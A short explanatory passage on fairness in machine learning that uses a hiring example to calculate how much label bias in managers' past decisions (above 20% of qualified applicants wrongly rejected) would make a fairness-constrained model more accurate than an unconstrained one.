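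With yes-or-no outcomes, the developer can calculate how much label bias it would take to change which model is preferred. In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 40% of the applicants in group 0 with strong CVs. If they wrongly rejected a share ν of the qualified ones, the true share of these applicants who are qualified is 0.4/(1 − ν). The fair model accepts these applicants and the unconstrained model rejects them, so the fair model is more accurate if more than half of them are qualified, which requires ν above 20%. People who disagree about the managers then only have to decide whether the managers rejected more than a fifth of the qualified applicants in this group.
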